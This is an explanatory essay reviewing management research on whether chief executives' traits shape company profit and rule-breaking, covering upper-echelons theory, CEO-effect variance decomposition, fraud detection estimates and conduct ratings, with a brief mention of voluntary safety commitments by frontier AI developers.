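# Chief Executive Traits and Corporate Rule-Breaking: What the Management Research Shows and What It Implies for AI Developers

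## What does it mean to say that a company reflects its chief executive?

Since the 1980s researchers in management, and later in accounting and finance, have studied whether what a company does depends on who runs it. Much of this work concerns strategy and profit. A smaller part examines whether companies under a certain kind of leader falsify their accounts more often, or break more safety and employment law. Investors, regulators, employees and customers can rarely see inside a company, but they often know a good deal about its chief executive from earlier jobs, court cases, interviews and treatment of critics. If they could tell from this whether the company would obey the law and keep its promises, they would have a warning long before any investigation began.

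After a large scandal, people often blame the chief executive's personality. *The origin of failure* (2017) lists Enron, WorldCom, Tyco and Parmalat among the corporate failures that commentators have attributed to managerial hubris, meaning overconfidence mixed with excessive pride, but acknowledges that the attribution is anecdotal. Such anecdotes start from the collapse and work back to the personality, so they leave out companies with equally proud leaders and clean records. A stronger explanation requires a theory of how a leader's character affects a company's conduct, and records of conduct that include companies that never made the news.

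### From a person to a decision

Upper-echelons theory comes from *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984), an article whose subtitle calls the organization "a reflection of its top managers". The abstract makes the more modest claim that managers' backgrounds partially predict a company's strategic choices and performance.

The theory starts from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for the fact that people lack the knowledge and mental capacity to work out the best option in a complicated situation. A large company's situation contains far more than one person can take in, so executives have to simplify it, and they do so in different ways. A review of the theory published by Newcastle University describes three filters that operate in sequence. Suppose a safety inspector writes to a company about a faulty machine. The first filter is a limited field of vision. A chief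 executive who came up through sales may spend the month with customers and never learn of the letter. The second is selective perception. Another chief executive may see the letter in a pile of forty documents and give it ten seconds. The third is interpretation. A chief executive who reads the letter closely still has to decide what it means, and someone who once lived through a factory fire will probably read it differently from someone who has spent a career fending off inspectors. These filters shape the executive's choice to repair the machine, contest the finding or do nothing, and that choice leads to an outcome.

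Hambrick (2007), in *Upper echelons theory*, restated the premise that executives' experiences, values and personalities greatly influence how they interpret the situations they face, and so affect their choices. "Greatly" is stronger than "partially", but the two claims are compatible, because a personality could have a large effect on how one executive reads a situation and still predict only a small part of what thousands of employees do. Researchers disagree about how large that part is, even for profit, where the data are best.

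In their 1984 theory, Hambrick and Mason expected the whole top management team to predict a company's behavior better than the chief executive alone. The Newcastle review cites later work by Papadakis and Barwise that found this for decision-making. Research on misconduct often applies the theory only to the chief executive, and so relies on what Hambrick and Mason considered the weaker predictor.

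### Age and schooling in place of psychology

Testing the theory requires some measure of an executive's outlook, but chief executives seldom take psychological tests for researchers. Hambrick and Mason instead used observable facts that ought to go with it: age, education, career history, social origins, financial position, and whether someone rose through production and accounting or through marketing and research. Researchers call such a stand-in a proxy measure. Anyone can collect these facts for hundreds of companies without asking permission, and a second researcher who repeats the work will get the same numbers.

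Early results gave the theory some support. In *An empirical test of upper-echelon theory*, Norburn and Birley (1986) gathered data on 953 top managers at the 150 largest companies in five US industries, including dairy, tyres and machine tools. They reported that managers' characteristics predicted differences in performance within industries. Other studies in the Newcastle review link younger managers to riskier choices, such as heavier spending on research.

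A study of this kind, though, finds a correlation between the managers' ages and the company's risks. It doesn't measure the filtering and interpreting that make up the theory, which critics call the black box. The critique *Managerial Discretion: Exploring the Black Box of Demographic Research* describes how the operational model reduces the whole psychological process to a single causal arrow. Young managers might take risks because they are bold, because they have a longer career in which to recover from failure, or because boards that have already chosen a risky course look for someone young. The correlation is consistent with all three explanations. The critique also notes that Hambrick and Mason relied on a 1958 experiment by Dearborn and Simon for the idea of selective perception, and that later replications found little support for it. Several scholars have called for a moratorium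 on demographic proxies.

Despite the criticism, Hambrick wrote in *Upper Echelons Theory* (2016), an entry in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, that dozens of studies had confirmed the theory's basic logic. He is probably right that leaders' backgrounds correlate with company outcomes more often than chance would predict, but the critics are right that these correlations don't establish why. An outsider who only wants a forecast can ignore the reason if the new cases resemble the old ones. An insurer, for example, can charge young drivers more without knowing why they crash, because it is insuring similar drivers on the same roads. But someone who wants to apply a correlation to a new kind of company or rule has to know what produced it.

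### How much room a leader has

Hambrick and Mason were also arguing against the view that leaders matter little to organizations. A year earlier, *Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) had sorted the field's schools partly by whether they took human behavior to be determined by circumstances or freely chosen. Population ecologists, following Hannan and Freeman, were firmly in the first group. They held that companies are inert because their plant and people do not transfer easily to other uses, law and cost make it hard to enter or leave a market, and they have to look legitimate to everyone they deal with. Institutional theorists such as DiMaggio and Powell stressed imitation, arguing that companies in one field grow alike because they face the same laws, professions and expectations. On either account, an oil refiner's accident record follows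 from the nature of refining, the age of the plant and the habits of the industry, and a new chief executive would change it very little.

In 1987, Hambrick and Finkelstein proposed reconciling these views through the concept of managerial discretion, which is how much freedom an executive has to act in a given situation. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews the research that followed. Discretion depends on the environment, the organization and the executive. In the environment, growing markets, volatile demand and products that differ between competitors widen it, while heavy regulation, concentrated industries and powerful suppliers or buyers narrow it. Inside the organization, spare cash widens it, while size, age, an entrenched culture and large sunk investments narrow it. Executives who believe they can control events also have more discretion, because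 they see options that more fatalistic colleagues miss. A company should resemble its leader where discretion is wide and its industry where discretion is narrow.

Some evidence supports the compromise that leaders matter more where they have more discretion. The Newcastle review cites findings that chief executives' characteristics affected performance more in the United States than in Japan, and that management teams' characteristics affected strategic change more in the computer industry than in natural gas. The concept of discretion is less well supported. Wangrow and colleagues searched more than 500 articles and found that few had tried to validate it, that most measured it by industry alone, and that many used the term merely as a convenient hook. The critique *Managerial Discretion* also points out a circularity. If executives' personalities shape how much room they think they have,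 then discretion is partly a trait of the leader and cannot be a clean measure of the leader's circumstances. Still, the field has moved toward the compromise. *Hambrick and Mason's "Upper Echelons Theory"* (Abatecola and Cristofaro, 2018) traces how later work steadily softened the 1984 assumption that leaders choose freely. Tests of discretion's role in rule-breaking came later and are fewer.

### How a leader's character could reach the shop floor

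A chief executive could contribute in several ways to an accountant falsifying a ledger or a shift manager blocking a fire exit, even without seeing either.

The most obvious way for a chief executive to cause rule-breaking is to order it. Investigators also find this the easiest to prove, because whoever received the order can testify. A chief executive can also do so without an order, by setting a profit figure or delivery date that staff cannot meet honestly, rewarding those who meet it and not asking how they did so. Such a leader can truthfully deny knowing about the fraud.

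Appointments influence a company more slowly and probably reach further, since the chief executive usually has a large say in who becomes finance chief, general counsel or head of safety. The best evidence for this route concerns performance, not misconduct. A 2003 study by Peterson and colleagues, described in the Newcastle review, found that chief executives' personalities affected company performance entirely through the way their management teams worked. Chief executives also influence a company through what they let pass and whom they are willing to hear. *Why Great Leaders Don't Take Yes for an Answer* argues that powerful and successful leaders hear "yes" far too often, so unethical choices go unchallenged. This is plausible advice to managers, but it isn't based on measurement. Finally, chief executives influence a company through its budget. Compliance officers, internal auditors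 and maintenance crews cost money now and prevent problems later, so a chief executive who cuts them sees the saving this year.

These routes take very different amounts of time. An order can take effect within a week, but a cut in maintenance may take ten years to cause an accident. If the company has a new chief executive by then, a dataset that matches each violation to the chief executive in office at the time will attribute the violation to the wrong person.

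### Fraud, violations and broken promises

"Rule-breaking" covers at least three kinds of conduct, with different evidence for each. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) explain in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that, under established legal practice, an act counts as fraud only if it involves misrepresentation, materiality (the falsehood must be important enough to matter) and intent. Only a court can establish intent, and the cases in their data all settled before a verdict, partly because directors' insurance does not cover executives whom a court convicts. So researchers mostly study alleged fraud or the wider category of financial misreporting, which includes accounts that are materially wrong for any reason.

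A regulatory violation is a breach of law that an agency has recorded in an enforcement action, for example over workplace safety, pollution or unpaid wages. It often requires only neglect, not deceit, and the neglect may occur many levels below head office. Regulatory violations and securities fraud sometimes overlap. When prosecutors indicted the auction house Sotheby's for price fixing, shareholders sued it for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on the arrangement. In an earlier dataset that Dyck and colleagues had assembled, 35% of the securities-fraud cases were failures to disclose a breach of another law.

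Companies also make promises that no law requires, such as to cut emissions by a certain date, publish test results, or hold back a product until it is safe. Most safety commitments by frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are of this kind. No inspector checks these promises and breaking one usually brings no penalty, so researchers have no official records from which to build a dataset. It can also be unclear whether a company has broken its promise, since the company chose the wording and may revise it. A voluntary promise can become a legal matter if the company misleads investors about it, because US securities law forbids untrue statements of material fact, but most broken promises will never lead to a legal case.

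Findings about one kind of rule-breaking may not apply to another. Accounting fraud is typically the work of a few people near the top who have decided to lie. A trait that predicts fraud might not predict whether a company blocks its fire exits or quietly drops a commitment once it becomes expensive.

### The misconduct that nobody finds

There is a further gap, between what companies do and what anyone finds out. Nearly every dataset in this field records detected misconduct. Dyck and colleagues tried to estimate how much it misses, at least for fraud. The arithmetic is simple:

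share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ chance that a fraud gets caught

The share of companies caught committing fraud is public, but the chance of getting caught is harder to find. Dyck and colleagues estimated it from the aftermath of the energy company Enron's collapse in late 2001, which also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, and its clients had to hire new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists, short sellers (investors who bet on falling share prices) and the clients' own gatekeepers, suddenly had strong reasons to examine the books. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million, and counted the frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If fraud was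 equally common in both groups, and if the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients, then the chance of detection in normal times is the rate of exposure among the other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's clients.

The estimated share of frauds that come to light depended on the measure of fraud. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for restated accounts (leaving out clerical errors), 0.47 for shareholder class actions and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two most, because new auditors are good at finding bad accounting but not price fixing. Pooling those two gives a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

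The two assumptions, if wrong, would bias the estimate in opposite directions. The scrutiny almost certainly missed some frauds, which would make the true detection rate even lower than estimated. The more serious problem would be if Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other companies, because the method would then count their extra fraud as extra detection, and the estimated rate would be too low. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant excess among Andersen's clients. The most worrying difference was that 16.4% of them had misstated accounts in those years, against 13.7% of other companies, a gap that chance could produce. Even if the gap was real, adjusting for it would raise the detection rate for restatements only from 0.34 to about 0.40. As a placebo test, they repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the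 special scrutiny had faded, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

Dividing by the detection rate, they estimate that in an average year between 1998 and 2005, 10% of large US listed companies were committing alleged securities fraud (the interval runs from 7% to 14%), and that 41% were misreporting their accounts in some way beyond clerical error. An earlier draft with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put detection at one quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven. Other methods give estimates ranging from 10–15% of companies newly listed on the stock market to 73% of chief executives manipulating their accounts to some degree. So the exact number deserves little weight, and it describes American accounting before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002 had fully taken hold. It is much safer to conclude that most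 fraud stays hidden. The rate at which inspectors catch safety or employment violations could be quite different.

Research on leaders has to account for how much fraud goes undetected and for whether some kinds of leader are caught more often than others. Suppose 1,000 companies have famous, abrasive chief executives and another 1,000 have obscure ones, and 100 companies in each group commit fraud. If reporters and short sellers watch the famous ones more closely and catch half their frauds, against a third in the other group, the records will show 50 frauds against 33. A researcher would find about 50% more fraud under abrasive leaders, even though the two groups behaved identically. The error can also run the other way if a domineering chief executive frightens off whistleblowers. Detection does vary for reasons unrelated to guilt, such as company size. Dyck and colleagues put the detection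 rate for class actions at 0.29 among companies below the $750 million line, against 0.47 for large ones, since lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. Lawsuit data will therefore understate the link between fraud and any trait that is more common among the heads of small companies.

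## How much of a company's performance depends on who runs it?

Leaders' influence on profit is easier to study than their influence on misconduct. Every listed company publishes a profit figure each year, even if some are false, while most fraud stays hidden. The longest-running attempts to measure a leader's influence therefore concern profit. They estimate the CEO effect, the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical method attributes to differences between chief executives. Published estimates for US companies range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. Researchers disagree about what to compare a chief executive with and how much of a good or bad record is luck. Studies of leaders' influence on rule-breaking face the same two problems.

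### Dividing up the variation

The usual measure of profitability is return on assets, a year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. Across several hundred companies over 20 years, this figure will vary a good deal. Variance measures this spread as the average squared difference between each figure and the overall average. Variance decomposition divides the variance among possible sources.

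The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor brought the method to research on leaders in *Leadership and organizational performance* (1972), a study of 167 large US companies from 1946 to 1965. They first predicted each company's profit from the average for that calendar year and measured how much this reduced the squared errors. Year explains a little, because a boom lifts most companies at once. They then added each industry's average, each company's own average over the whole period, and finally the average under each chief executive. They credited each factor with the extra variation it explained when it was added, and counted the rest, such as a good year followed by a bad one under the same person, as unexplained. Lieberson and O'Connor attributed 14.5% of the variation in return on sales to chief executives.

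They seemed unsure whether that was a lot. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) points out that they wrote in one place that leadership does matter, and in another that emphasizing it may obscure far more powerful environmental influences. Most later estimates fell between 10% and 20%, and writers have cited that range to support whichever view they held. The organization theorist James March called the top executives of large corporations "virtually interchangeable", while Hambrick thought the same evidence showed considerable influence.

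*Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) estimated that chief executives account for about 22% of the variance in return on assets among large US companies. That share can reasonably be read as large or small, because variance is in squared units and hard to picture. The variance between chief executives was 13.7 and the total variance was 62.8, and taking square roots converts these to percentage points. Chief executives typically moved return on assets about 3.7 points above or below what their circumstances would predict, which is a lot when the average company earned 4.6%. But knowing every chief executive's contribution exactly, and nothing else, would reduce the typical error in forecasting a company's return on assets only from 7.9 points to 7.0.

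The order in which the factors enter a stepwise analysis makes a large difference because they overlap. Almost every chief executive in these datasets runs one company, and every company belongs to one industry. If a company earns high profits for 20 years under four leaders, the credit could belong to the company or to the four people, and the analysis gives it to whichever enters first. Quigley and Graffin found a CEO effect of 18.0% when chief executives entered last and 52.8% when they entered first. The second figure is close to what industry, company and chief executive explain together, because the averages under each leader already reflect the differences between companies and industries. Hambrick and Quigley defend entering chief executives last because a leader's circumstances exist before the leader arrives. This rule is cautious, since it credits the company with anything its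 successive leaders had in common, including skill.

Other methods try to avoid the choice of order. In 2007, Crossland and Hambrick entered all the factors at once and counted their overlap separately, which gave a CEO effect of 13.4% for 108 US companies. A second estimator gave 30.4% for the same companies. Hambrick and Quigley suspect that the second figure is inflated, because the estimator did not account for chief executives being nested within companies and because the sample was not random. Multilevel models, which have since become common, are designed for nested data. They estimate how widely leaders differ in general instead of taking each leader's average at face value. Profits fluctuate, so five-year averages would differ somewhat even if all the leaders were identical, and the model allows for this variation before attributing any differences to the leaders.

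### What to compare a chief executive with

All of these methods compare a chief executive with the company's average over the whole period. Hambrick and Quigley object that this average includes the chief executive's own results and those of everyone who came later. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) gives the example of a company with three successive chief executives who serve for the same number of years. Its score on some measure is 5 under the first, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. The company's average is 9, so the older methods credit the second chief executive with a contribution of 1, although the score doubled under her. Hambrick and Quigley's "CEO in context" technique compares her score with the one she inherited and credits her with 5. The contribution of the third chief executive, who took over a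 company already in good shape, drops from 3 to 2.

The technique replaces the industry's long-run average with the profitability of the rest of the industry in the same year. It replaces the company's long-run average with two measures from before the chief executive arrived. These are the company's return on assets over the previous two years and the ratio of its stock-market value to its accounting value, compared with the industry norm, which roughly gauges how healthy investors thought the company was.

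The choice of technique can greatly change a chief executive's rating, as it does for Lou Gerstner at IBM. He took over in 1993, when the company had been losing money, and beat the rest of the industry in seven of his nine years. His successor, Sam Palmisano, inherited a thriving company, which earned even more under him. The older technique judges Gerstner against IBM's average over both tenures and puts him 3.7 points below expectation, in the bottom fifth of chief executives in the sample. The new technique puts him 6.0 points above expectation, in the top tenth. The older rating seems wrong as a measure of what changed when Gerstner arrived.

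Hambrick and Quigley ran three methods on the same data, which covered 830 chief executives at 315 US companies from 1992 to 2011. The results, as percentages of the variation in return on assets, were:

| Method | Year | Industry | Company | Chief executive | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, chief executive last | 2.5 | 9.2 | 29.8 | 16.3 | 42.2 |
| Multilevel model | 2.1 | 3.2 | 24.2 | 20.4 | 50.2 |
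| CEO in context | 2.5 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 38.5 | 40.0 |

The share attributed to chief executives roughly doubles, and most of the increase comes out of the company's share. Hambrick and Quigley argue that this shift isn't automatic, because if leaders didn't matter, profits would stay near the inherited level and the company and CEO effects would both be small.

That would be true if inherited profit were a good guide to what the company would earn anyway, but in their own estimates it is a poor one. A company that earned 10 points more than another before its new chief executive arrived could expect, other things being equal, to earn only 2.6 points more afterwards. Suppose a company keeps earning its extra 10 points under an unremarkable new chief executive because it has a lasting advantage, such as a valuable patent, that investors have not fully priced in. The technique would attribute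 most of those points to the new chief executive. The example with scores of 5, 10 and 12 leaves out this problem because it treats the inherited score as exactly what the company would have achieved under anyone.

To test their technique, Hambrick and Quigley grouped industries by how much discretion they allow managers. A panel of academics had rated computers near the top and natural gas pipelines near the bottom. The CEO effect rose from 28.3% in low-discretion industries to 35.0% in the middle group and 42.4% in the high group, as the theory predicts, whereas both older methods gave the middle group the smallest effect. This is some evidence for the technique, but it is weaker than it looks. High-discretion industries also tend to have fast growth and volatile demand, which leave more room for luck, so a method that wrongly attributed luck to CEOs would produce the same pattern.

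### How much chance alone produces

Suppose we observe 100 companies for 15 years, and each has three chief executives who serve five years apiece. If we replace every profit figure with a random number, the chief executives have no influence on the results, so the CEO effect should be zero. The stepwise method will still produce an estimate of about 13%.

To see why, consider one company. The average of five random numbers is almost never exactly the average of the whole fifteen, so one of the three leaders will look good and another bad. The method has no way to tell this from talent. The size of the error follows from counting. There are 1,500 figures, and once the overall average is fixed, 1,499 of them can vary freely. Pure noise spreads evenly, on average, over these 1,499 degrees of freedom, as statisticians call them. The 100 company averages use up 99. Each company also has three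 averages for its chief executives, but once the company's own average is fixed only two of the three can vary freely, so the chief executives use up 200. Their expected share of the variation is therefore

200 ÷ 1,499 ≈ 13%

The rule holds up in larger datasets. Quigley and Graffin ran the stepwise method on random numbers arranged like their real data, with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly observations. The rule gives an expected chief executive effect of (3,627 − 1,399) ÷ 20,347, or 10.95%, and the average over their 100 trials was 11.0%. The error grows as tenures get shorter, because there are more leaders to fit to the same number of years.

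There is a standard correction. The share of variation that a model explains is its R-squared, which can only rise as the researcher adds factors, even useless ones. Adjusted R-squared charges for each one:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of degrees of freedom the model has used. In the example with 100 companies, the company and chief executive averages use 299, so noise gives an R-squared of 299 ÷ 1,499, or about 20%. Putting that into the formula gives exactly zero, so on average the correction removes the whole error. But this assumes that each year's noise is independent of the last, which is seldom true in business. A lucky year usually changes the odds that the next one will be lucky too.

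### The dispute over luck

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that earlier studies had credited chief executives with results that were due to chance. Using data on large US companies from 1993 to 2012, he measured a CEO effect of 17.7%, in line with earlier work. He then repeated the analysis on data in which no real CEO effect could exist. He kept the companies, industries and tenures the same but replaced every profit figure with a random number from a distribution with the same average and spread. Over 100 trials, chief executives still accounted for 13.3% of the variation on average. After subtracting 13.8%, the upper end of the likely range for chance, he concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from luck.

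Quigley and Graffin agreed with Fitza's test but disagreed with his interpretation of the results. They rebuilt his sample and got similar results. Using adjusted R-squared then reduced the CEO effect to zero in the random data, but only from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data. Their multilevel model also found a CEO effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

Quigley and Graffin were right that Fitza's test overstated the effect of luck. His random numbers varied as much as actual profits do, so the test treated all the variation in profit as luck, including the part that comes from real differences between industries and companies. The distortion from luck should be proportional to the amount of luck. In Quigley and Graffin's data, 44% of the variation was unexplained. Luck large enough to produce that much unexplained variation would account for about 6 of the 18 percentage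 points attributed to chief executives, whereas Fitza's procedure would subtract at least 11. Subtracting 6 leaves about 12%, close to the adjusted figure.

Their reply was weaker on luck that coincides with one person's time in office. They admitted that they had not dealt with it, and gave the example of Mary Barra, who became head of General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches from before her time. They suggested that such accidents would probably cancel out over many chief executives, since luck hides as many distinctive leaders as it creates. That would be true of an average, but the CEO effect is a variance, and independent luck adds to a variance. Suppose half of all leaders truly add 2 points to profit and half subtract 2, so that the variance is 4. Now suppose a coin toss gives each leader 2 more points or 2 fewer. A quarter end up at +4, a quarter at −4 and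 half at zero. Luck has hidden the effects of half the leaders, but the variance has doubled to 8.

Fitza (2017) claimed in his rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects profit, the effect of leaders is "almost indistinguishable" from the effect of chance, whichever method the researcher uses. He noted that the random numbers in his original test had been independent of each other. In real companies, the effects of a popular product or a war that raises the oil price can last for several years, which may be most of one leader's tenure.

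In the example of 100 companies, suppose again that no chief executive has any influence, but that half of each year's luck carries over to the next year, half of that to the year after, and so on. This persistence raises the expected CEO effect from 13% to about 26%, and adjusted R-squared only lowers it to about 18%. A multilevel model that treats the years as independent will also attribute some of this luck to chief executives, because a lucky five-year run produces the same pattern as a good leader. So a CEO effect of 13% or 22% in real data doesn't by itself prove that leaders matter.

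A good chief executive's influence can last from year to year, as luck can, so a researcher who attributed all persistence in performance to luck would miss the effect of leaders. Researchers can tell the two apart by timing, because luck fades gradually regardless of who is in office, while a leader's effect should roughly start and stop with their tenure. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used a multilevel model that estimates the carry-over from year to year separately from the differences between chief executives. They concluded that Fitza's claim that the CEO effect can hardly be distinguished from chance was unwarranted. They also judged the recent, much larger estimates of the effect to be spurious.

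The best known of those larger estimates, the 38.5% from "CEO in context", shrinks after the ordinary correction for chance. With 830 chief executives and 4,866 yearly observations, noise that is independent from year to year would by itself produce a CEO effect of about 17% of the variation that the contextual measures left unexplained. Adjusting Hambrick and Quigley's published figures for this gives about 30%. *The "CEO in context" technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study on a sample seven times as large, with 33,996 yearly observations. It generally confirmed that the technique gives a high CEO effect, but using adjusted R-squared reduced the effect markedly, to about a third of the variation. The effect was also smaller in larger companies and under chief executives with longer tenures. Lasting luck could explain part of the tenure result, because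 luck has more time to average out over 15 years than over three. There are other possible explanations, such as boards quickly dismissing people with very bad results.

Another way to test how much chief executives matter is to check whether patterns found in one set of data help to predict company performance in another. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* observes that nearly all earlier studies measured the effect on the same data they had used to fit their models, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. *Contextualized CEO Effect* describes recent evidence that the effect is negligible on fresh data, and argues that the standard numerical records leave too much out. Adding text about chief executives' careers and their companies' situations raised the share of variation in performance that could be predicted on fresh data by 3.54 percentage points.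 The gain is modest, but a leader can have a large influence that nobody could have predicted from a biography.

Overall, the evidence suggests that chief executives have a real but modest effect on profit at large US listed companies. The stepwise method's estimate is about 13% after correcting for independent noise, and some of that is probably lasting luck. But comparing chief executives with their company's long-run average hides some of what leaders like Gerstner achieved. Estimates above 30% rely on a baseline that can't reliably separate a strong company from a strong leader.

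### Private and public companies

Nearly all of this research covers companies listed on a stock exchange, because private companies in most countries don't have to publish their accounts. Sweden requires both kinds to report to the government. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, used Swedish records from 1997 to 2013 to compare 1,501 private companies with 178 listed ones, all with roughly 250 or more employees. In a multilevel model, chief executives accounted for 23.8% of the variation in return on assets at the private companies and 16.6% at the listed ones. To make the two groups more comparable, the researchers also matched 174 companies of each kind on industry, average profitability and total assets, and the gap widened to 27.6% against 16.4%.

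There were reasons to expect either public or private companies to depend more on their chief executives. The owners of a private company are often few and can overrule its chief executive, it has less access to capital, and its leaders tend to be wary of risk. But its chief executive doesn't have to meet quarterly profit targets, faces fewer rules on disclosure and boards, and answers to fewer outsiders. This greater freedom fits the result better, but Quigley and colleagues say their method can't explain why the gap exists. When they looked for an explanation, they found that the private companies had less spare cash, more debt and lower levels of strategic risk, all of which should have limited their leaders' influence.

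The study's model treats each year's unexplained variation in performance as independent, so if the fortunes of private companies rise and fall in longer waves, that could account for some of the gap between private and public companies. The study found a gap in the same direction on three other financial measures. It also found that 25% of private chief executives over- or underperformed expectations by more than 4 percentage points of return on assets, compared with 15% of public ones.

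The gap is about as large as the change over time in the United States. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) estimated that the CEO effect rose from 13.8% in 1950–1969 to 22.9% in 1990–2009. Quigley and Hambrick attribute the rise to investors and the public accepting a wider range of moves, pay that rewards bold bets, and shareholders who press for change. If they are right, the CEO effect depends on time and place, so an estimate from one setting is a weak guide to another. Swedish private companies, for example, may differ a good deal from American ones.

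### Why a CEO effect says nothing about character

A CEO effect measures how far leaders' results deviate from expectation in either direction. The method squares each deviation, so a leader who ruins a company adds as much to the total as one who rescues it. Roughly half of all chief executives must fall below expectations, because the expectations are averages. Quigley and colleagues find a larger effect at private companies, meaning that results there differ more from one leader to another. They warn against concluding that private companies have better chief executives.

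The size of the CEO effect doesn't show which traits matter. A variance decomposition includes only a label for each chief executive, so an analysis of 830 people contains no information about them except which years each one was in charge. A CEO effect of 20% could come from differences in intelligence, caution, industry knowledge, vanity or contacts, or from a mixture that varies from company to company. To link results to a trait, researchers have to measure the trait separately and see whether it goes with better or worse outcomes.

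The CEO effect suggests a rough limit on how much any one trait could explain. Hambrick and Quigley point out that particular attributes of chief executives can matter only as far as chief executives matter at all. If leaders account for 15% of the variation in some outcome, then narcissism, one trait among many, should account for a good deal less. But a trait could explain more than the CEO effect suggests, because boards and chief executives tend to choose each other, which researchers call matching. Suppose one company always hires cautious engineers and another always hires salespeople who like risk. The difference between their leaders never shows up as a change within either company, so the stepwise method counts it as a company effect.

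The matching of leaders to companies also makes it harder to tell what the leaders caused. A board that wants a new strategy will often hire a new chief executive to carry it out. The method then attributes to that person results that might have followed under anyone the board would have picked.

Profit is also an imperfect test of leadership because it depends on more than a leader's decisions. A chief executive can approve a new factory but cannot make customers buy what it produces. Wernicke and colleagues therefore argue for measuring leaders' influence on deliberate policies, such as how a company treats its employees or the environment, which depend less on chance. By that reasoning, leaders could account for more of a company's conduct than of its profit.

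## How much of a company's rule-breaking depends on who runs it?

Wernicke and colleagues tested this reasoning on corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that go beyond what the law requires and benefit people other than a company's owners. Chief executives plausibly have a large say in such policies, since 71% of companies in a 2007 United Nations survey named the chief executive as the person in charge of them. Social responsibility differs from obeying the law, but the study's ratings count bad conduct as well as good, so they are a closer measure of rule-breaking than profit is.

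### Ratings of good and bad conduct

Wernicke and colleagues took most of their data from KLD, an investment firm that began rating listed US companies in 1991. KLD's raters mark each item on a list of strengths and concerns as present or absent, under six headings (community, diversity, employees, environment, human rights and products). A company with six strengths and four concerns scores 2. The sample covers 1,199 chief executives at 819 companies from 1993 to 2015. To check that the results did not depend on one firm's judgments, they repeated the analysis for 380 chief executives at 298 US companies with Asset4, a Thomson Reuters database built from more than 250 indicators.

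They used the "CEO in context" technique, which measures leaders against what they inherited. They first accounted for the calendar year and the average rating of the rest of the industry that year, then for the company's rating, profitability and spare resources in the two years before the chief executive took over. The CEO effect is the extra variation that a label for each chief executive then explains. They measured it with adjusted R-squared, so the estimates from this technique already include the standard correction for using so many labels.

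Chief executives accounted for 29.8% of the variation in the KLD ratings and 30.3% in the Asset4 ratings. Inherited conditions accounted for more, at 33.8% and 42.7% respectively. The chief executives' share varied little across categories, from 26.4% for employees and products to 28.3% for community.

When Wernicke and colleagues analyzed strengths and concerns separately, the CEO effect was 26.5% for strengths and 21.2% for concerns. The industry's share was 2.4% for strengths and 13.5% for concerns, and the year's share was 1.5% and 9.3%. The larger industry share for concerns would make sense if misconduct depends partly on the kind of work a company does. A mining company will probably attract more environmental concerns than a software company under any leader. The 21.2% figure is more relevant to rule-breaking, although a KLD concern need not involve breaking any law.

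Because a board may change a company's policies and its leader together, Wernicke and colleagues also looked separately at 359 handovers that followed a death, an illness or a normal retirement. They defined a normal retirement as the departure of a CEO aged 63 to 71 from a company with above-median profitability. The CEO effect in these handovers was 26.9%, not much lower than in the full sample. This only partly solves the problem, because the board still chose the new CEO even if it did not choose when the old one left.

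The effect was also larger where leaders have more discretion. It was 32.7% in industries that allow managers a lot of freedom and 27.0% in industries that allow little. It was 32.9% for chief executives who inherited plentiful resources and 27.0% for those who inherited scarce ones. Both differences are in the direction that upper-echelons theory predicts, but they are small, and Wernicke and colleagues give no margin of error for either.

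A more basic reason to doubt the 30% is that the sample has only 1,199 chief executives at 819 companies, so at least 439 companies contribute just one each. At those companies, the technique compares the leader only with the predecessor's last two years and attributes any later change in the rating to the leader, apart from industry-wide or economy-wide trends. Such a change could come from a merger the predecessor negotiated or a lawsuit over something that happened ten years earlier.

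Wernicke and colleagues also applied the older methods to the KLD ratings, so conduct can be compared with profit. In the table below, the stepwise and multilevel figures for profit come from Quigley and Graffin, and the "CEO in context" figure comes from Hambrick and Quigley, after the correction for chance.

| Method | CEO effect on profit (%) | CEO effect on conduct ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
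| Stepwise, chief executive last | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| Multilevel model | 21.8 | 22.3 |
| CEO in context | about 30 | 29.8 |

The two columns are almost identical. Leaders may happen to matter equally for profit and conduct, or the estimates may depend more on the method and on features the datasets share than on the outcome. For example, tenures are of similar length in both datasets, and a company's rating, like its profit, tends to resemble the previous year's. Either way, these figures don't support the idea that leaders account for more of a company's conduct than of its profit.

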